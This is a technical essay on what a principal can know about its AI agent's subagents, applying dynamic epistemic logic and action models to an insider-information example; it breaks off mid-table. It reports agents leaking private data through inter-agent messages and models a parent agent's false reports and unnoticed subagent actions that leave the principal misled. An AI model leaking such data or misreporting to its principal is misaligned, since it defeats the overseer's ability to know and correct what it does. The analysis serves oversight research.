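# What a principal knows when its AI agent creates, merges or ends subagents: a test with epistemic action models

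## Principals, subagents and knowledge as possible worlds

Many AI agents now delegate work. A person or organisation (the principal) gives a task to an AI agent (the parent agent), which divides it, creates subagents for the parts and combines their results. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of this way of working, names Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the software that supports it. Each subagent has its own context, which is the text a language-model agent has before it when it produces its next step. In the research system of *SearchSwarm* (2026), a subagent starts with a fresh context, does its searching there and returns only a condensed result. The parent agent in that system cannot observe the steps in between, and the principal is one step further removed from them.

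The principal is responsible for what such a system does, and often also for what its parts get to know. According to *MasDrift* (2026), a user who delegates authority also restricts which information may reach which audience, and expects the restriction to hold as the task passes from agent to agent. Checking the finished work does not show whether the restriction held. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, after sending another agent the patient's complete medical record. Across 4,979 recorded runs, 27.2% of final outputs contained private data that the task did not require. When they also counted messages between agents and shared memory, the figure rose to 68.9% of runs. In the 41.7% that make up the difference, someone who read only the outputs would have missed the leak.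 The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that generation, so the exact rates are dated.

After a parent agent creates, merges or ends subagents, the principal may no longer be able to say what a given subagent knows. This problem can be stated exactly in dynamic epistemic logic, the branch of logic that computes how events change what agents know. No published study appears to have used the logic for this purpose. The definitions of worlds, knowledge and belief below are standard, but the takeover example and the test built on it do not come from the literature.

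### The takeover example

Suppose that a bank, the principal p, uses a parent agent a to research companies, and that a has two subagents, s and t. Fact q is "the price of a takeover has been agreed". Fact r is "the regulator will approve it". By stipulation each fact is harmless alone, and the two together are inside information, on which nobody may trade. (A real compliance officer would probably worry about q by itself. The stipulation puts the danger in the combination, which matters once subagents can pool what they know.)

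Securities law gives the bank a reason to care about what its decision-makers know. In the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* treats a trade as made on the basis of inside information if the trader was aware of the information at the time. A firm has a defence if the individual who made the decision was not aware and the firm had reasonable policies, which may include policies that keep such individuals from becoming aware. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), on market abuse, has a similar defence, which requires the firm's internal arrangements to have ensured that neither the person who decided nor anyone who may have influenced the decision had the information. Both defences depend on what a human knew, and it is an open question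 how a court would treat a subagent that knew it. But it is clear that a firm may have to show what a decision-maker did not know, which it cannot do with a record of the trade.

### Worlds, knowledge and belief

Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the reading of knowledge that most logicians still use. An agent's information rules out some ways things might be and leaves others possible, and the agent knows whatever is true in all those that remain. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, sums this up as the elimination of uncertainty. Logicians call the ways things might be possible worlds. Two facts give four of them:

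- w₁, where q and r are both true (the actual world)
- w₂, where only q is true
- w₃, where only r is true
- w₄, where neither is true

An epistemic model M consists of a set of worlds, a specification of the facts true in each, and a relation Rᵢ for every agent i. The relation links world w to world v if agent i, in w, considers v possible. When the relation stands for knowledge, this means that i cannot tell the two worlds apart. The truth clause for "agent i knows φ", written Kᵢφ, is then:

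M, w ⊨ Kᵢφ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v such that w Rᵢ v

The sign ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true at the world on its left. In words, agent i knows φ at w exactly when φ is true at every world that i considers possible from w.

At the start of the example, none of the agents p, a, s and t can tell any two worlds apart, so each agent's relation links every world to every world, including itself. Fact q is true in the actual world w₁, but s does not know q, because s also considers w₃ possible and q is false there. Now suppose that s finds out whether q is true and learns nothing else. Its relation then links only worlds where q has the same truth value, so it links w₁ with w₂ and w₃ with w₄. At w₁, s now considers only w₁ and w₂ possible, and q is true in both, so Kₛq holds. s still does not know r, which is false in w₂.

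An agent *knows whether* q, written Kwᵢq, if it knows q or knows not-q. Wang gives an equivalent clause, that q has the same truth value in any two worlds the agent considers possible. For oversight this is often more useful than knowledge that q, because it also covers a subagent that has learned that no price has been agreed. Wang imagines a student who wants to know whether he has passed an exam without asking directly. He asks whether he or a classmate passed, and whether it is true that he passed if the classmate did. He passed if both answers are yes, and failed if either is no. A subagent could learn whether q in the same way from the answers to "q or r?" and "if r, then q?", although neither answer states q. A principal that searched the messages for a statement of q would find none, which is a reason to compute what s knows instead of listing what other agents told it.

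The truth clause alone allows an agent to "know" a falsehood. If an agent's relation doesn't link the actual world to itself, φ can be false there but true at every world the agent considers possible. Knowledge therefore requires a reflexive relation, one that links every world to itself, so that Kᵢφ holds at a world only if φ is true there. Belief, written Bᵢφ, has the same truth clause but doesn't require reflexivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Hintikka and many later logicians take this to be the defining difference between knowledge and belief.

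The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) lists the assumptions about the agent that correspond to other properties of the relation. If the relation is transitive, then whenever the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If it is Euclidean (whenever w links to both u and v, u also links to v), then whenever the agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. If it is serial, so that every world links to at least one world, the agent's knowledge or belief is consistent. S5, the logic that computer scientists commonly use for knowledge, makes the relation reflexive, transitive and Euclidean. KD45, the common logic of belief, replaces reflexivity with seriality. Philosophers dispute whether real knowers always know when they don't know something, and Hintikka denied that they do.

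φ can be any formula, including one about knowledge. KₚKwₛq holds at w₁ exactly when, at each world the principal considers possible at w₁, the worlds that s considers possible *there* agree about q. Such formulas can require more worlds than there are combinations of facts. The Stanford entry on epistemic logic gives a small example in which two agents both know a certain fact, but one of them does not know that the other knows it. The model needs three worlds, two of which have identical facts and differ only in what an agent knows.

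All this describes a single moment. The logicians Plaza, Gerbrandy and Groeneveld had worked out how announcements, to everyone or to a closed group, change what agents know. In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (1999), Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki extended the method to many more kinds of event and modelled events the same way as worlds. An action model is a set of possible events, with a relation for each agent that links the events that agent cannot tell apart.

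### The test

After an event, the principal p may be informed, uninformed or misled about whether subagent s knows whether q. Which of these holds depends on the worlds that p considers possible in the situation that actually results.

| Result | Kwₛq at the worlds the principal considers possible |
|---|---|
| Informed | has the same truth value in all of them, and it is the actual one |
| Uninformed | is true in some and false in others |
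| Misled | has the same truth value in all of them, and it is the wrong one |

The principal is informed before any event. In all four worlds, s does not know whether q, so p knows that s does not know.

The principal can pass the test without knowing whether q is true. Suppose s looks up whether the price has been agreed, and everyone can see it looking but nobody else sees the answer. Now s's relation links w₁ with w₂ and w₃ with w₄, as before, while p's still links all four worlds. The subagent knows q in w₁ and w₂ and not-q in w₃ and w₄, so Kwₛq is true in all four worlds. KₚKwₛq therefore holds, and the principal is informed. But p considers both w₁ and w₃ possible, so it does not know whether q is true. As Wang mentions, I can know whether you know whether something is so without knowing it myself.

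The word "whether" matters here because if the test required the principal to know *that* s knows q, any principal who passed would also know q. Only truths can be known, so q holds at every world where Kₛq holds. If Kₛq holds at every world that p considers possible, then so does q, and p knows q. A compliance officer who must avoid inside information could therefore never check that Kₛq holds, but can check Kwₛq.

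Now suppose the principal p is uninformed and cannot tell whether s has looked. Whether s has looked does not depend on q or r, so the model needs two copies of each of the four worlds, one in which s has looked and one in which it has not. The principal's relation links all eight copies. Among the four where s has looked, s's relation links only worlds that agree about q. Among the other four, it links every world to every world. The actual world is the copy of w₁ where s has looked, so s knows q. But p also considers it possible that s has not looked, and in those copies s does not know whether q is true.

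The same eight worlds can model a misled principal if p's relation leads from every world only to the four in which s has not looked. The principal then falsely believes that s does not know whether q. Baltag and colleagues have a scenario of this form with three children, A, B and C. A and B have mud on their faces, C is clean, and each child can see only the other two. They all know that at least one of them is dirty. While C sleeps, A and B tell each other that they do not know whether they are dirty. If A were clean, B would have seen two clean faces and known that she was the dirty one, so A learns from B's ignorance that he is dirty. B learns that she is dirty in the same way. C wakes up still believing that A does not know. In the model, the actual world is no longer among those that C considers possible.

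Being misled is worse for an overseer than being uninformed. In the eight-world case, the uninformed principal knows that it cannot answer the question, so, unlike the misled principal, it has a reason to ask.

The three results cover every case so long as the principal considers at least one world possible. Baltag and colleagues show how this condition can fail. If A and B now announce to everyone that they know whether they are dirty, C no longer considers any world possible. By the truth clause, C then believes everything, and the test would return both "informed" and "misled".

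The test for q can also count a principal as informed when it is wrong about what else s has learned. Suppose that s has secretly learned r, and the principal believes that s has learned nothing. The principal counts as informed about q because it is right that s does not know whether q. Running the same test for r exposes the mistake. A principal that is informed about q and about r separately can also tell whether s knows both.

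## How an action model changes what each agent knows

So far, the only support for the eight-world models of the uninformed and the misled principal is that they look right. An action model replaces that judgement with a calculation. A modeller describes the situation before an event and the event itself, and an operation called the product update combines the two descriptions into a model of the situation afterwards. The definitions below are standard, and the calculations for the takeover example were done for this report.

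### Pairs of worlds and events

An action model A consists of a set of events, a precondition for each event, and a relation →ᵢ for every agent i. The precondition of event e, written pre(e), is a formula that must be true for e to happen. We write e →ᵢ f if, when e happens, agent i considers it possible that f is happening.

The product update of an epistemic model M with an action model A is a new epistemic model, M ⊗ A:

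- Its worlds are the pairs (w, e) of a world and an event such that M, w ⊨ pre(e).
- (w, e) Rᵢ (v, f) if and only if w Rᵢ v and e →ᵢ f.
- A fact is true at (w, e) if and only if it was true at w.

The pair (w, e) stands for the situation in which the world was w and then e happened. If w was the actual world and e is the event that took place, (w, e) is the actual world afterwards. Under the second clause, an agent links two pairs only if it could not tell the worlds apart and could not tell the events apart. Baltag and colleagues justify this by treating an agent's uncertainty about the world as independent of its uncertainty about the event, except that some events cannot happen in some worlds.

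Agents learn through that exception. A file that is always right can state q only in a world where q is true. After an agent reads q in such a file, the new model therefore has no pair that combines what the agent read with a world where q is false. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Communication Actions* (Benevides and Lima, 2019) gives an example in which three players hold one card each, which allows six deals. One player shows her card to another while the third looks on. The card may be any of the three, so there are three possible events. Six deals and three events make 18 pairs, but in each deal she can show only the card she holds, so six pairs remain.

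The third clause suits events like reading a file, which leave the facts unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *More on action models and the Logic of Epistemic Actions* describes an extension for events that also change facts, as when somebody flips a switch and "the light is on" becomes false. Neither form of the update changes which agents exist, so modelling the creation or ending of a subagent will require a further extension.

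### One reading in three versions

Suppose that subagent s can open a file that correctly records whether the takeover price has been agreed (fact q). Three events are possible:

- **yes**: s reads that q is true. The precondition is q.
- **no**: s reads that q is false. The precondition is not-q.
- **idle**: nothing happens. The precondition is a formula that is always true, so this event is possible in every world.

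In all three versions, the actual world is w₁, where q and r are both true, and the actual event is *yes*. Subagent s can tell all the events apart, so its relation links each event only to itself. For now, the parent agent a and the other subagent t see as much as the principal p does. Before the event, no agent can tell any of the four worlds apart, so whatever they can tell apart afterwards is due to the event.

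In the *seen* reading, the principal sees that s opens the file but not what the file says. The action model needs only *yes* and *no*, because p knows that one of them is happening, and p's relation links both events to both. Four worlds and two events make eight combinations, of which four satisfy the preconditions:

- (w₁, yes) and (w₂, yes), which s links to each other and to themselves
- (w₃, no) and (w₄, no), which s also links to each other and to themselves

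For the principal, each of the four pairs is linked to all four. The links are the same as in the earlier example, where everyone could see s looking up the answer, so the principal is again informed without knowing whether q is true.

In the *suspected* reading, the principal cannot tell whether s has opened the file. The action model now includes *idle*, and p's relation links all three events to each other. Eight of the twelve world-event combinations survive, because *idle* is possible in all four worlds and each world also allows one of the two readings.

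| Pairs | Pairs that s considers possible there | Pairs that p considers possible there | Kwₛq |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁, yes), (w₂, yes) | these two | all eight | true |
| (w₃, no), (w₄, no) | these two | all eight | true |
| (w₁, idle), (w₂, idle), (w₃, idle), (w₄, idle) | these four | all eight | false |

The actual pair is (w₁, yes). The resulting model is the previous section's eight-world model of the uninformed principal, with each copy of a world labelled by the event that produced it.

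In the *unnoticed* reading, the principal assumes that nothing happened. The events, preconditions, eight pairs and s's links are the same as in the suspected reading. The only difference is p's relation on events, which leads from *yes*, *no* and *idle* to *idle* alone. After the update, p's links from every pair lead to the four *idle* pairs, as in the earlier model of the misled principal.

| Reading | Events | Pairs | Pairs the principal considers possible | Result |
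|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 2 | 4 | all four | Informed |
| Suspected | 3 | 8 | all eight | Uninformed |
| Unnoticed | 3 | 8 | the four *idle* pairs | Misled |

Subagent s does and learns the same thing in every row, so an overseer could not predict the result from s's behaviour alone.

Some textbooks exclude the unnoticed reading by definition. *Logics for Epistemic Actions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 2022) points out that the standard textbook on dynamic epistemic logic requires every agent's relation on events to be an equivalence relation, which links every event to itself. The paper's own definition has no such requirement, so it also covers events such as cheating in a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a theorem that if an agent's relations on worlds and on events are both reflexive, its relation after the update is reflexive too. The agent then always considers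 the actual pair of world and event possible. A principal that starts without false beliefs and never rules out the event that is really happening can therefore end up uninformed, but not misled.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an axiom for knowledge after an event that yields the same results without listing any pairs. Under this axiom, agent i knows φ after e if and only if, for every event f with e →ᵢ f, i knew beforehand that φ would be true if f happened. In the seen reading, the principal considers *yes* and *no* possible, and it knew beforehand that s would know whether q after either. In the suspected reading, it also considers *idle* possible, after which s would not know, so it cannot tell whether s knows. In the unnoticed reading, it considers only *idle* possible and wrongly concludes that s does not know. Oversight therefore depends on what the principal knew beforehand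 about the effects of each possible event and on which events it can rule out.

The number of pairs can also grow quickly. If s has ten chances to open the file, and p can never tell whether it took them, each update doubles the number of pairs, from 4 at the start to 4,096 at the end. Most of these are redundant. Once s has read the file, it learns nothing by reading it again, and no formula about q, r and the agents' knowledge depends on which chance s took, so eight worlds are enough. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) calls this kind of reduction indispensable in practice, because sequences of updates otherwise tend to produce very large models.

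### A truthful report from the parent agent

Suppose that in the suspected reading the parent agent, a, can see whether s opens the file, but not what the file says. Its relation links *yes* and *no* to each other and *idle* only to itself. The update gives the same eight pairs as before, with the same links for p and s, but a can now distinguish the four pairs in which s has read the file from the four in which it has not. At the actual pair, a knows that s knows whether q, but a does not know q.

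The principal p still does not know whether s knows whether q, but it now knows that a could answer that question, because at each of the eight pairs a either knows that s knows whether q or knows that s does not.

Let a report, in the hearing of all, that s knows whether q. The action model for the report has one event, which every agent links to itself. Its precondition is KₐKwₛq: a truthful report requires the parent agent to know that what it reports is so. The precondition is true at the four pairs in which s has read the file and false at the four *idle* pairs, so the update removes the latter:

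- (w₁, yes, report) and (w₂, yes, report), where s knows q
- (w₃, no, report) and (w₄, no, report), where s knows not-q

The principal links these four to each other. Kwₛq is true in all of them, so the principal is informed. Apart from the labels, this model is the same as the one the seen reading produced, including every agent's links. The principal therefore learns as much from a truthful witness's report as from seeing the event. It still doesn't learn the inside information, because it considers both (w₁, yes, report) and (w₃, no, report) possible.

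Baltag and colleagues reach a similar result with the three muddy children. In one of their scenarios, C wakes up and suspects that A and B have just told each other that they do not know whether they are dirty. A and B then announce to everyone that they do know, which amounts to admitting the private exchange. All three children then know as much about who is dirty as they would have if C had heard everything.

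A parent agent's report helps the principal only if the parent has information the principal lacks. Bolander models a question with three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "I don't know", each with a precondition about what the answering agent knows. If p asks a whether s knows whether q, and a has watched s, the answer is "yes" at the four reading pairs and "no" at the four *idle* pairs. Either answer makes the principal informed. If a has seen no more than p, it can truthfully answer only "I don't know" at each of the eight pairs, so its answer removes none of them.

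When the principal hears no report, what it can conclude depends on a's instructions. Suppose that a must report whenever it knows that s knows whether q, and that p can rely on this. Silence then has the precondition ¬KₐKwₛq (the sign ¬ means "not"), which is false at the four reading pairs. The update removes those pairs, and p learns from the silence that s has not read the file. If a may choose whether to report, silence is possible at all eight pairs and p learns nothing from it. A principal therefore learns more when its agent has a standing duty to report than when reporting is optional, even if the same reports arrive.

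All this assumes that agent a tells the truth. To model a principal that trusts a possibly mistaken or dishonest parent agent, one can add a false report, with precondition ¬KₐKwₛq, and let p's relation lead from both reports to the true one. If s has not opened the file and a reports that s knows whether q, the previously uninformed principal considers only the four reading pairs possible, so it falsely believes that s knows whether q.

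Nor does a truthful report help in the unnoticed reading, where it removes every pair that the principal still considers possible.

### Where the links come from

Logicians have names for the common patterns of links. An event is *public* if every agent links it only to itself, as with the parent agent's report. It is *semi-private* if some agents know exactly which event is happening, while the others know only that it is one of several, as in the seen reading. It is *private* if the outsiders' links lead only to an event in which nothing happens, as in the unnoticed reading. Baltag and colleagues also mention private announcements that another agent suspects, as in the suspected reading.

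The modeller sets each of these patterns by deciding which events to include and who can tell them apart; the logic does not derive them from a description of what happened. The update then computes the consequences. In the takeover example, the modeller assumed that the principal cannot tell whether s has opened the file, and it followed from the update that the principal is uninformed.

The choice of events is easy to get wrong. The suspected reading needs the event *no*, which never happens in the example because s reads that q is true, but which p has to consider possible. With only *yes* and *idle*, six pairs satisfy the preconditions, and the principal is uninformed, as it should be, until the parent agent reports that s knows *whether* q. The only pairs in which s has read the file are (w₁, yes) and (w₂, yes), and q is true in both, so the principal wrongly learns q from the report.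 In the bank, this model would wrongly imply that a harmless compliance report had revealed the agreed price. Baltag and colleagues similarly had to include several announcements that C must consider A and B might have made. They write that formalizing an informal description of an event is often difficult, and that their own model of C's suspicion was the last of several versions.

The modeller must also choose what the insiders think the outsiders noticed. In the suspected reading, s knows that the principal suspects it. Suppose instead that s believes the principal has noticed nothing, as a subagent might if it did not know that somebody was monitoring it. Baltag and colleagues describe a scenario of this form, in which C only pretends to sleep. For the takeover example, the action model then needs two copies of the three events, one for what p considers possible and one for what s believes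 p believes. The number of pairs rises from 8 to 16. The principal is uninformed, as before, but s has a false belief about the principal. The test would not detect this difference, because it covers only what p knows about s.

Outsiders can also mistake one event for another. Ardeshir and Ramezanian (2013) call this wrong learning in *Epistemic Learning Programs*. Their example is a colour-blind agent who looks at a green ball and sees a blue one. Suppose that the principal sees s open the file and wrongly concludes that the file shows no price has been agreed. The principal's links lead from *yes* to *no*, and after the update it considers only (w₃, no) and (w₄, no) possible. Since s knows whether q at both pairs and at the actual one, the principal is right that s knows and counts as informed, even though it is wrong about the answer.

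In other cases the action model gives agents knowledge that nobody meant them to have. In *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions*, Nalls and Bjorndahl (2017) imagine that Carl announces in French, in front of Anne and Bob, whether a company policy has passed. Bob speaks French and Anne does not. The obvious action model has two events, "passed" and "not passed", which Bob can tell apart and Anne cannot. After the update Bob knows whether the policy has passed, as he should. But Anne also knows that he does, even though nothing in the example implies that she knows he speaks French. They argue that this happens because the action model is in effect common knowledge, meaning that all the agents know who can tell which events apart, know that the others know it, and so on.

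The seen reading has the same hidden assumption, that the principal knows s can read any file it opens. If the file is encrypted and the principal does not know whether s has the key, the modeller must add the fact "s has the key", which doubles the number of worlds to eight. The modeller must also add a third event, in which s opens the file and fails to read it. Each world allows exactly one of the three events, so there are eight world-event pairs. The principal links them all, so it is uninformed even though it watched s open the file.

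Nalls and Bjorndahl make the corresponding repair to their own example, then show that a small change in the background requires another action model. If Anne does speak French and is unsure only whether Bob does, the event in which Bob fails to understand has to be split in two, because Anne can now tell what Carl said. The modeller finds the right model by first working out what the agents ought to be uncertain about, and Nalls and Bjorndahl call this choice "problematically post hoc". Their criticism also applies to the takeover example. The three versions of the reading show what follows once somebody has specified what the principal can see, but they do not prove that a principal will be informed, uninformed or misled when a subagent reads a file. The calculation is most useful where the consequences are hard to guess, as with the missing *no* event.

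Several researchers have tried to make the choice of links more systematic. Nalls and Bjorndahl propose letting each agent's uncertainty about events vary from world to world, so that other agents can be uncertain about it too. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015) has the modeller write separate statements about who observes an action and under what conditions. An agent may be a full observer, a partial observer who knows that somebody is finding something out but not the result, or oblivious. A principal is a partial observer of a reading it sees and oblivious to one it doesn't notice. None of these classes fits a principal that only suspects a reading has happened.

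Such languages still need a rule for agents that the modeller does not mention. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020), which works with two such languages, treats an agent as oblivious unless the modeller states otherwise. This default is not neutral in a study of oversight, because if the modeller forgets to specify what the principal can see, the principal is misled in the model, whatever the real system would have let it see.

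Another approach attaches conditions to the links themselves. In *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019), an agent checks whether a box is red, and agents in other rooms cannot observe what it is doing. The action model has the same three events as the suspected reading: the agent sees that the box is red, it sees that the box is not red, or nothing happens. Bolander uses a link condition of this kind for a father who wraps his daughter's birthday present. An agent has a link to "nothing happened" only if that agent is somewhere else. The same action model therefore works wherever the daughter is, and her location determines what she can observe. For a principal and its subagents, access to a log could replace presence in a room, but the modeller would still have to find out what the log records and whether the principal reads it.

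## What a principal can lose, and what the model takes for granted

A modeller can turn an informed principal into an uninformed or misled one by changing the principal's links. But some conclusions hold whatever the links are. If the set of agents stays the same and events don't change the facts, then once a principal knows that s knows whether q, it can never lose that knowledge. But if it knows that s does *not* know whether q, it can lose that knowledge at the next event. The applications to the takeover example below do not come from the literature.

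### What survives every update

A *positive formula* is built from facts and negated facts using only "and", "or" and "knows", so "knows" is never negated. Kwₛq is positive because it is short for "Kₛq or Kₛ¬q". KₚKwₛq is also positive, but ¬Kwₛq is not.

Suppose that a positive formula φ is true at world w and that event e can happen there. Then φ is also true at the pair (w, e). The proof starts with the shortest formulas and works up to longer ones:

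- **Facts and negated facts.** By the third clause of the product update, the same facts are true at (w, e) as at w.
- **"And" and "or".** If "ψ and χ" is true at w, then ψ and χ are both true there. Both are shorter formulas, so both stay true at (w, e), and so does "ψ and χ". For "ψ or χ", it is enough that one of the two stays true.
- **"Knows".** Suppose that Kᵢψ is true at w, and take any pair (v, f) that agent i considers possible at (w, e). By the second clause, i links (w, e) to (v, f) only if it already linked w to v. Since i knew ψ at w, ψ was true at v. It is shorter than Kᵢψ, so it stays true at (v, f). Therefore ψ is true at every pair that i considers possible, and Kᵢψ is true at (w, e).

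Every link after the update comes from a link before it, so an event can remove possibilities from an agent's view or split them into several copies, but it cannot bring back a possibility the agent had excluded. The proof doesn't require the links to be reflexive, so the result holds for belief as well as knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related theorem by Hans van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi about public announcements. They define a class of "preserved" formulas, which includes all positive formulas and statements of common knowledge, and prove that each remains true after someone announces it. The proof above extends the idea to all action models, including those for private and misleading events.

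Formulas that deny knowledge have no such guarantee. The standard example is a *Moore sentence*, such as "it is raining, but you do not know it", which can be true until somebody tells you. Suppose that at the start of the takeover example, the bank's lawyers truthfully tell all four agents that a price has been agreed and that s does not know it. Their statement is true only at w₁ and w₂, so the update removes w₃ and w₄. Now s considers only w₁ and w₂ possible, so it knows q, and the lawyers' statement is no longer true.

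This asymmetry is awkward for the bank because the two insider-trading defences described earlier depend on what a decision-maker did not know. A finding that s knows whether q remains valid after later events, but to keep relying on a finding that s does not know, the bank has to show for every later event either that it did not happen or that s learned nothing about q from it.

The result requires both that the facts stay the same and that the set of agents is fixed. Suppose s has read that a price has been agreed, but the deal may since have collapsed without s noticing. Then s no longer knows whether there is an agreed price, and a principal that understands this no longer knows that s knows. A modeller can avoid this problem by putting a date in the fact, because no later event can change whether the parties had agreed a price by noon on Monday. The second condition fails whenever a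 parent agent creates, merges or ends a subagent.

### Perfect recall and no miracles

The second clause of the product update says that an agent links two pairs if *and* only if it linked the worlds and links the events. The preservation proof uses only the "only if" half. In *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (2008), van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues relate each half to a property of the agent. They compare dynamic epistemic logic with an approach that sets out all possible histories at once. A history is a sequence of events, and an agent's relation links the histories that it cannot tell apart. If a model of this kind comes from repeated product updates, its agents have three properties:

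- **Perfect recall.** If an agent cannot tell two histories apart now, it could not tell them apart one event earlier.
- **No miracles.** If an agent cannot tell two histories apart, and each continues with an event that the agent cannot tell from the other, it still cannot tell the longer histories apart.
- **Synchronicity.** An agent never confuses histories of different lengths, so it always knows how many events have happened.

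Perfect recall is the "only if" half. An agent with perfect recall never loses a distinction it has drawn, so positive formulas that are true stay true. If s could read the file and later be unable to tell w₁ from w₃, then Kwₛq could become false again, and the principal could lose its knowledge of it too. Language-model agents do forget, so perfect recall is a substantial assumption.

No miracles is the "if" half, and it limits what agents can learn. In the suspected reading, the principal could not tell the four worlds apart beforehand and cannot tell whether a reading took place or nothing happened. Without the no-miracles property, it might still learn from the event that s has read the file. The finding that the principal is uninformed therefore depends on this property, just as the preservation result depends on perfect recall.

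Synchronicity is easier to overlook. It is why the suspected reading needs the event *idle*, because the principal knows that a step has passed but not whether s used it. If subagents can act at any time and the principal has no idea how often they have acted, the modeller has to include enough *idle* steps to cover the possibilities.

Van Benthem and colleagues also prove a converse. Product updates can generate any history model with these three properties if three further conditions hold: events do not change the facts, histories that agree on every formula about facts and knowledge allow the same events, and each event can happen in only finitely many histories of a given length. (Their no-miracles condition is slightly weaker than the one above, because it compares only histories connected by some chain of agents' links.) They call such agents "idealized". A modeller who uses product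 updates assumes agents of this kind, whatever the action model.

### Correcting a misled principal

Because updates never restore a possibility, they have no good way to correct a false belief. Take the unnoticed reading, after which the principal wrongly believes that s does not know whether q. The actual pair is (w₁, yes), and the principal's links lead from there to the four *idle* pairs. Now the parent agent truthfully announces to everyone that s knows q. The announcement is a single event with precondition Kₛq, which is true at only two of the eight pairs:

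- (w₁, yes) and (w₂, yes) remain, because s knows q there.
- (w₃, no) and (w₄, no) disappear, because s knows not-q there.
- The four *idle* pairs disappear, because s does not know whether q there.

All the principal's links led to *idle* pairs, so it now considers nothing possible. Like C in the muddy children example, it therefore believes everything, including both that s knows q and that s does not, and both that there is an agreed price and that there is none. Before the announcement, it had a false belief about s but sensible beliefs about much else. Announcing only that s knows *whether* q does not help either, as noted in the previous section.

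In these logics, if an agent believes a factual claim and somebody publicly announces that it is false, the agent comes to believe every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general limitation. One way to prevent it is to allow only announcements that are consistent with what every agent believes, but that also rules out the announcement needed to correct a misled principal.

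The opposite mistake is harder to correct. Suppose the principal has trusted a false report that s knows whether q. This belief has positive content, so by the preservation result the principal keeps it after every later event. A truthful retraction again leaves the principal with no pairs that it considers possible.

A principal that wrongly believes s to be ignorant is better off, because it believes that s does not know whether q, and later events can make it give up a belief of this kind. Suppose s opens the same file again after the unnoticed reading, and this time the principal sees it do so. The principal still starts from the four *idle* pairs, but each now continues with s reading the answer. In all four, s ends up knowing whether q, so the principal is informed. It has not learned q, and no formula about the facts and the agents' present beliefs distinguishes its picture from the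 truth. It is wrong only about the past, since it thinks s has just learned the answer for the first time. That could matter a great deal to the bank if s made a trade between the two readings.

So repeating the event in front of this principal can correct it, but telling it what happened can't. People can usually learn from being told, dropping the belief that turned out to be wrong and keeping most of the others. The theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson founded in 1985, sets conditions for doing this. For example, after revision the agent should believe the new information, and its beliefs should be consistent unless the new information contradicts itself. The theory traditionally dealt with one agent and its beliefs about facts.

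Researchers have not settled how to extend this to several agents who have beliefs about each other. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, write that there is "no established theory" of how to update a model of possible worlds when a belief proves false. They restate the classical conditions for many agents and examine several methods. The simplest keeps the old model if the new belief is consistent with it. Otherwise it starts again from a model in which no agent believes anything beyond logical truths, and adds the new belief to that. This keeps everyone consistent, but agents can lose beliefs they had no reason to give up. In one example, agents *a* and *b* both believe a certain fact. When *a* learns that it is false, *b* stops believing it too, although *b* has heard nothing.

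A more careful method changes the facts in each world the agent considers possible, just enough to make the new belief true. Other agents keep their beliefs about the facts. Thielscher and Son show that one version of this method meets all their conditions, including those for repeated revision, provided that the underlying rule for changing facts meets the classical conditions.

However, the new information has to be about facts, not about what somebody believes. The method could correct a principal that wrongly believes no price has been agreed, but it cannot take "s knows q" as input. Treating "s has read the file" as a fact would not solve this. In the unnoticed reading, the version that meets all the conditions would make this fact true in each of the four pairs that the principal considers possible, but leave s's links in those pairs unchanged. The principal would believe that s has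 read the file but that s still does not know whether a price has been agreed.

An older approach, the plausibility models of Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, handles this case better. Each agent ranks the worlds and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. If new information rules those out, it falls back on the next most plausible. Suppose that the principal doesn't exclude the four reading pairs but ranks them below the four *idle* pairs. At first, it still wrongly believes that s is ignorant. When the parent agent announces that s knows whether q, the announcement rules out the *idle* pairs, so the principal falls back on the reading pairs and is informed. This correction is possible only if the principal considered a secret reading unlikely rather than impossible. As Thielscher and Son point out, such models require each agent to have a ranking in advance. For the bank, somebody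 would have to decide how plausible the principal finds each secret action its subagents might take.

### Knowledge that nobody gave the principal

In the example by Nalls and Bjorndahl from the previous section, Carl announces in French whether a policy has passed. Under the obvious action model, Anne comes to know that Bob has understood, and Bob comes to know that Anne has *not*. The action model represents their knowledge of French only by including or omitting links, and these are the same in every world, so Anne cannot be wrong about Bob in any world. This is what Nalls and Bjorndahl mean when they call the action model "effectively common knowledge".

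In the takeover example, the principal gets two kinds of knowledge in this way. One is knowledge of what could have happened. In the suspected reading, s does not know whether r at any of the eight pairs, so the principal is informed about r (that the regulator will approve the takeover). It is informed only because the modeller included no event in which s learns r. Suppose that, for all the principal knows, the file might also record the regulator's decision. The action model then needs seven events:

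- one in which nothing happens
- two in which s reads only about the price
- four in which s reads about both, one for each combination of answers

Of the 28 combinations of worlds and events, 12 satisfy the preconditions. In four of them s knows whether r, so the principal is uninformed about r. In both models s reads that a price has been agreed. Since q and r are inside information only in combination, the bank would be wrongly reassured about inside information, its main concern, if it relied on the smaller model.

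The principal also gets knowledge of who can observe what. The previous section found that if the parent agent must report whenever it knows that s knows whether q, its silence shows that s has not read the file. This assumes the principal knows that the parent agent can see s open files. Suppose that monitoring may be on or off, and that only the parent agent knows which. There are now 16 pairs, because each of the eight has a version with monitoring on and one with monitoring off. What the principal can conclude depends on what it hears:

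| What the principal hears | Pairs that remain | Pairs among them where s has read the file | Result |
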